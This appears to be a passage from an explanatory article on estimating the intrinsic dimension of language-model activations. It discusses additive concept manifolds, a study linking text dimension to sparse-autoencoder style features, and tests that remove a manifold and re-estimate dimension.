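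An interaction between the mean and σ would make sense. Distributions centred on 400 and 500 barely overlap when σ = 20 but are nearly the same when σ = 200, so a model that tracks the whole distribution might need a large step between the two means in the first case and a small one in the second. If the mean and σ combine additively, the step is identical in both cases.

The sheet still has dimension 2, because two numbers determine each point on it. The additive model's failure matters for methods that decompose activations, since a curve fitted at one value of σ doesn't describe the activations at another. It may matter less for unrelated concepts. The mean and spread of one distribution are closely linked, and the additive model could hold between a text's date and its language while failing within each. But this defence requires deciding where one concept ends and the next begins, and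 the additive model gives no rule for that.

### From the parts back to the whole

None of these studies derives the dimension of a whole activation from its parts. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, come closer by relating the estimated dimension of a text to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They estimated each text's dimension by applying the persistent-homology estimator to the last-layer vectors of all its tokens. Scientific texts had an average dimension of about 8, encyclopaedic and news texts 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. These values are similar to the 7 that Sharma and Kaplan found for the tokens of a single passage.

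Features that respond to formal, academic style were more active in texts of low dimension, and those that respond to personal or narrative style were more active in texts of high dimension. The strongest correlations were about 0.4, so any one feature accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in dimension between texts.

To test whether style causes the difference, Pedashenko and colleagues had another language model rewrite 40 texts to match the description of each feature, then estimated the dimension again. Rewriting towards personal and narrative features raised the average estimate to about 9 or more. Rewriting towards academic features raised some estimates, lowered others and left the rest unchanged, although the correlations had predicted a fall. Rewriting also changes vocabulary and repetition, which are correlated with the estimate. So the experiment shows that style can affect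 the dimension of a text, but the effect can't be attributed to one component of the activations.

A more direct test would subtract one manifold from the activations and estimate d again. Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace for character counts, but they measured the loss instead of the dimension. If the count varies independently of everything else, subtracting its curve should lower the true dimension by 1. Removing all six directions of the subspace could lower it further, because other concepts may use them too.

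The change would be easy to miss in a high-dimensional activation, because at d = 90 the sampling error of a TwoNN estimate from 10,000 points is about 1. The estimate could even rise when a dimension is removed. For example, subtracting the random brightness from the handwritten digits of Ansuini and colleagues would have removed one true dimension but raised the estimate.
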